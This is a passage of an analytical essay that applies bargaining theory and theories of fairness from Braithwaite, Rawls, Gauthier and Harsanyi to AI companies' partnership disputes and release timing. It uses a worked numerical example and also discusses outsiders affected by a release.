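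In many cases, a partner's fallback payoff is the loss it bears until a replacement is in place. Suppose that without Claude the Department loses 5 a month at first, and that this loss falls steadily to zero over six months as other models take over. The total loss is 15. If the Department can keep using Claude for the first three months of that changeover, it loses only 3.75. Halving the time left removes three quarters of the loss, so an estimate that is a few months out of date can be badly wrong.

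The analyst should give ranges and calculate the prediction before looking at the outcome. Suppose E's exit loss is between 15.3 and 61.4, and every other loss is 100. The analyst should then predict that E and C will release after 3 to 5 months if exit is the threat point, or after 3.9 to 6 months if exit is only a limit. A release after 3.5 months would fit only the first version, one after 5.5 months would fit only the second, and one after 4.5 months would fit both. A release after 8 months would fit neither unless C had more procedural power, and the analyst would need independent evidence of that.

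Anthropic's refusal shows that it preferred its prospects without a deal to the terms on offer, at least if it chose deliberately. But explaining the refusal by that preference is circular, because the preference was inferred from the refusal. Board papers, budgets, offers from other partners and internal forecasts of a lawsuit would be better evidence of its fallback payoff.

### Observations that would count against the bargaining account

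Some terms could stay the same even if the theory is right. A partner's better exit option should have no effect if that partner would still rather stay, and when the partners can pay each other, it may change only the payment. Evidence that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to end exclusivity before OpenAI had a serious alternative to Azure would be more damaging to the theory. It would also count against the theory if the full terms showed OpenAI paying more for its freedom as its legal position and alternatives improved.

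In the Pentagon dispute, if the Department accepted from another company the same two exceptions that it refused to accept from Anthropic, with similar alternatives available, then the permitted uses were probably not the real obstacle. Retaliation or political hostility would better explain the breakdown. If Anthropic kept its exceptions despite a boycott that it knew to be lawful and ruinous, Eldar and Ørberg's explanation would become more likely, because no plausible fallback would account for the refusal.

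The bargaining account predicts that a company that falls behind its rivals will drop a safety promise that puts it at a disadvantage, unless the rivals keep theirs or breaking the promise would hurt it more than keeping it. If a company kept such a promise while its rivals pulled ahead, and no customers, staff or regulators would punish it for a breach, that would be strong evidence that something other than its fallback determined its choice.

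## Whether fallback payoffs ought to count

A company may keep a costly promise, even when nobody would punish a breach, simply because it thinks it ought to. So far, bargaining theory has been used to predict what partners will agree on, but a correct prediction doesn't make an agreement fair. When E's fallback loss falls to 34 and the release moves from month 6 to month 4, C can accept the theory's explanation and still object to the change.

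The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) distinguishes using game theory to explain moral practices from using it to justify them. It describes simulations by Brian Skyrms in which randomly paired players each demand a third, a half or two thirds of some good, and both get nothing if their demands exceed the whole. More successful demands become more common, and most starting populations end up with everyone demanding half. This may help explain why equal shares seem natural to us, but it doesn't show that anyone has a reason to demand only half.

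### Two musicians and a wall

The philosopher Richard Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, used bargaining theory to justify a division. Luke, a classical pianist, and Matthew, a jazz trumpeter, live next door to each other and can hear each other play. The encyclopedia gives these payoffs for an evening:

| | Luke's payoff | Matthew's payoff |
|---|---|---|
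| Only Luke plays | 1 | 2/9 |
| Only Matthew plays | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |

Luke prefers silence to both of them playing their instruments at once, while Matthew would rather they both play. Braithwaite supposed that both would play if they couldn't agree. That is Luke's worst outcome but not Matthew's, so Matthew has what philosophers call a threat advantage. Braithwaite recommended that Matthew play on 26 evenings for every 17 on which Luke plays.

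The Nash solution would treat Luke much worse, giving Matthew 13 evenings out of 14 with the same fallback. If the fallback were silence, Matthew would get about 69% of the evenings. He would still get more than half because Luke quite enjoys listening to him, while Matthew gets little enjoyment from Luke's piano.

Matthew wouldn't need to refuse equal shares, which would give him an average payoff of 0.61 instead of the 0.11 he gets when both play. An arbitrator therefore can't defend an unequal division by saying that Matthew would refuse anything else. Braithwaite needs the stronger claim that Matthew's better fallback makes it fair for him to have more evenings.

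### Rawls's objection

In *Justice as Fairness* (1958), the political philosopher John Rawls rejected that claim. He objected to using game theory to analyse fairness, but not to using it to explain how rational egoists behave. Suppose Matthew plays the drums, Luke plays violin sonatas, and Matthew doesn't care whether Luke is playing. Matthew's fallback is then his best outcome, so by Braithwaite's method it is fair for him to drum as often as he likes.

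Rawls (1999) writes in *A Theory of Justice* that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice". He points out that trial by combat also settles disputes, and that people adopt principles of justice to avoid deciding matters by force and cunning. Such principles have to rank claims by something other than the claimants' social position or capacity to intimidate. In Rawls's view, Braithwaite's analysis lacks a morally acceptable starting point.

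Rawls starts from the original position, in which people choose principles for their society without knowing their class, talents or aims. Nobody can hold out for better terms, because nobody knows which terms would be better for them. If E and C had to choose a rule for joint releases before knowing which of them would have the good fallback, neither could shape the rule to suit itself.

Rawls later judged whether everyone gains by comparison with equal division. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, argues that this comparison doesn't determine which gains are fair. Everyone may be better off than under equality both in the arrangement that is best for the worst-off group and in the one with the highest average income. A fair starting point for E and C would likewise leave them with a range of dates to choose from.

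Rawls was also writing about the basic rules of a society. He could accept two companies bargaining hard over a release date if the laws of property and contract were just. His objection applies more directly to the rules on who owns the system and who may release it, and those rules largely determine each company's fallback payoff.

### Gauthier's proviso

In *Morals by agreement* (Gauthier, 1986), the philosopher David Gauthier keeps fallbacks but restricts which ones count. He refuses to start from the threat point or from whatever the parties would get by preying on each other. Instead he adapts John Locke's condition that people who take land must leave "enough, and as good" for others. His version, the proviso, forbids anyone to improve their own situation through interaction that worsens someone else's.

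Hubin and Lambeth (1988), in *Providing for Rights*, spell out the two comparisons this requires. E worsens C's situation if C would have been better off without E. E betters its own situation through the interaction if E does better than it would have without C.

Suppose E and C would each lose 100 if the other had never existed, because neither could have built the system alone. E now looks for leverage, and the Nash bargaining solution determines the date.

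| What E does | Fallback losses (E, C) | Does the proviso allow it? | Release after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds another company to work with | 34, 100 | Yes | 4 months |
| Copies C's work and prepares to release alone | 12.8, 144 | No, so both start from 100 | 6 months |
| Builds its own version without C | 12.8, 144 | Yes | 2 months |

In the first case, E may leave. *Right Constraints?* (Lehning, 1990) explains that the proviso forbids worsening another person's situation but allows failing to improve it. In the second case, E's release would leave C 44 worse off than if E had never existed, and E far better off than if C had never existed. E may keep the copy in case C goes bankrupt, but the proviso rules out using it to get an earlier date.

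The third case is harder to accept. E's release hurts C just as much, but E would have built and released the same system if C had never existed, so E hasn't gained through the interaction. Gauthier says the same about a man who dumps waste in a river and kills the fish downstream. The man would dump it whether or not anyone lived downstream, so he isn't taking advantage of anyone. By this reasoning, the proviso wouldn't help Luke either, because Matthew could play every evening in peace if Luke didn't exist.

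Hubin and Lambeth also object that one of Gauthier's wordings allows a person to worsen another's situation whenever this is necessary to avoid worsening their own, however unequal the losses. If E has its own version, releasing it today instead of next month spares E a loss of only 1 but leaves C worse off by 23. They add that the proviso excuses harm that someone else would have done anyway. If a rival is about to release a similar system, E can argue that C would be no better off without E.

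The proviso may also forbid too much. Hubin and Lambeth observe that punishing a wrongdoer can leave the wrongdoer worse off and the punisher better off, for instance by deterring others. Self-enforcing agreements depend on such penalties. Hubin and Lambeth suggest reading the proviso as part of a theory for a world where everybody complies, but then it gives C little guidance once E has broken its word.

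Gauthier's best argument concerns agreements that nobody enforces. The blog post *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009) quotes him as writing that someone whose goods you have seized may have to accept your deal but "will not voluntarily comply". A partner who gets month 2 by threatening the other should therefore expect trouble later. In models of limited commitment, however, C complies, because it loses 100 at month 2 and would lose 144 by leaving.

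Gauthier's argument therefore depends on people refusing unfair terms even when refusing leaves them worse off. He argues that this disposition benefits those who have it, because they can cooperate with one another where others can't. Critics doubt that people can recognise the disposition reliably enough for this to work.

Rawls and Gauthier disagree mainly about luck. Suppose C's fallback is good only because its engineers are unusually gifted. Gauthier thinks people have a right to use their own powers, so C may bargain from that fallback. Rawls counts talent among the accidents that shouldn't affect a society's basic principles. Anyone who thinks people are entitled to what their talents bring them will find Gauthier's starting point fairer.

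### Fixed equal weights

Utilitarians would give E's and C's losses the same weight whatever their fallbacks. John Harsanyi argued for utilitarianism with a thought experiment similar to Rawls's. In this case, someone with an equal chance of being E or C would expect to lose 36 if the release comes after 6 months, 40 after 4, and 52 after 2. They would choose month 6, even after hearing that E had found another partner.

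E, with a fallback loss of 34, would rather leave than accept month 6. This limits which agreements are possible, but it doesn't make E's losses more important than C's. If E leaves, the partners lose 134 between them, so a utilitarian would also rather make a concession than let the partnership end. The smallest concession that keeps E is a move to month 5.83, which raises their combined loss only from 72 to about 72.1. A utilitarian has no reason to go further, to month 4.

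A defender of bargaining can answer that E owes C only what it has agreed to, so C has no claim to the extra months. The utilitarian thinks E ought to accept month 6 even without a promise, because by staying E loses 2 and saves C from losing 64. They agree about what E will do but disagree about whether E may put a small loss of its own ahead of a much larger one to its partner.

Equal weights require a common unit, and choosing one may already involve a moral judgment. Rawls, who also rejects threat advantage, objects to adding up payoffs because he doesn't allow larger gains for some people to make up for losses to others.

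Disagreement about fairness can prevent an agreement. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) consider two AI systems that must make the same choice to get anything. One choice gives them 4 and 1, and the other gives them 2 each. The first maximises the equally weighted sum of payoffs, the second maximises the lower payoff, and a coin toss between them maximises the product of expected payoffs. If different companies train their systems on different fairness principles, the systems may choose differently and get nothing. In experiments, systems that could switch between principles cooperated more, though this can also make a system easier to exploit.

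### People with no seat

E and C's release may also affect people who take no part in the talks, such as those whose jobs, privacy or safety it puts at risk. Suppose these outsiders together lose 2(12 − x)² if the release comes after x months. This is only one possibility, since some outsiders may well want the system early. With fallback losses of 100 each, E and C still agree on month 6, and would do so even if the outsiders' losses were ten times as large. The outsiders' preferences have no weight because neither partner needs their consent.

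The partners' combined loss is smallest at month 6, when they lose 72 and the outsiders also lose 72. Waiting until month 9 would raise the partners' loss by 18, to 90, but cut the outsiders' loss by 54, to 18. An agreement can therefore be efficient for E and C but bad overall, because its efficiency is measured only by their own payoffs. Side payments between E and C don't help, as the drug companies' settlements showed.

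In Coase's story, the outsiders would pay the partners to wait. A large number of strangers would have to organise and raise the money. Many people would also think it wrong to make them pay to avoid a risk someone else is imposing on them.

Gauthier's proviso gives the outsiders little protection. E and C don't gain from the outsiders' presence, so the outsiders are in the same position as the people downstream. Utilitarians count everyone's losses and so arrive at month 9. In 1958 Rawls gave equal liberty to everyone "participating in a practice, or affected by it", so he also denied that a person must take part in the talks to have a claim.

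### A veto, a representative or a law

The best argument for giving outsiders a veto is that nobody should have to bear a serious risk without consenting to it, but a veto can increase the total loss. Suppose the outsiders lose nothing if the system is never released. Without payments, they would accept no date before month 12. E would lose 144 by waiting that long but only 100 if the partnership broke up, so there would be no release. The partners would then lose 200 in total, compared with the 144 that everyone together would lose if the release came at month 6.

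With payments, all three could agree on month 9. If they split the gain equally, the outsiders would receive about 49 for a harm of 18. The veto gives the outsiders a threat advantage too, so anyone who objects to Matthew's should also be uneasy about theirs. If every outsider had a separate veto, a single person could stop the release. A veto is easier to defend when the harm would be irreversible and no payment could make up for it, because the risk of no release may then be worth taking.

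A representative could bargain for the outsiders without being able to block a release. How much this helps them depends on what happens if talks fail. Suppose E can release alone, with the same losses as before (12.8 for E and 144 for C). The outsiders would then lose 288, so their representative should accept almost any delay. Adding the representative to the Nash solution as a third party moves the release only from month 2 to about month 2.5.

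The representative would do more good if the partners had a duty to count the outsiders' losses equally with their own, and they would then choose month 9. The case for this arrangement is that someone who knows the outsiders' situation can judge each release on its merits, which a general rule can't do. But the partners would have to honour the duty when it went against their own interests, and they might prefer to appoint a representative who rarely objected.

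The law can protect the outsiders without their having to bargain. If a law forbids release before month 9 and both partners' fallback losses are 100, they will release at month 9. The law also removes E's threat to release earlier, either alone or with another company that the law covers. Such a law can apply even when both partners want an early date, just as people can't legally sell themselves into slavery even if both sides would gain.

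The difficulty is choosing the date. If the law set it at month 11, E would lose 121 by waiting and would rather break up the partnership. Lawmakers could instead make the partners pay for whatever harm they cause. If E and C could also pay each other, they would choose month 9, since they would bear everyone's losses. This works only if a court can trace the harm to the release and the partners have enough money to pay for it, which they wouldn't after a large enough disaster.

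Supporters of a veto and supporters of legal protection disagree about whether it is wrong to impose a risk on people without their consent. If it is, compensating them afterwards isn't enough. But if imposing a risk is acceptable when the rules protect everyone's interests fairly, a veto gives each person too much power over everyone else.

People who aren't born yet can't consent, appoint a representative or vote for lawmakers. Even Rawls's original position doesn't protect them automatically. The people in it know that they all live at the same time, so they could agree to save nothing for later generations. Rawls had to add a separate assumption about their motives to prevent this.
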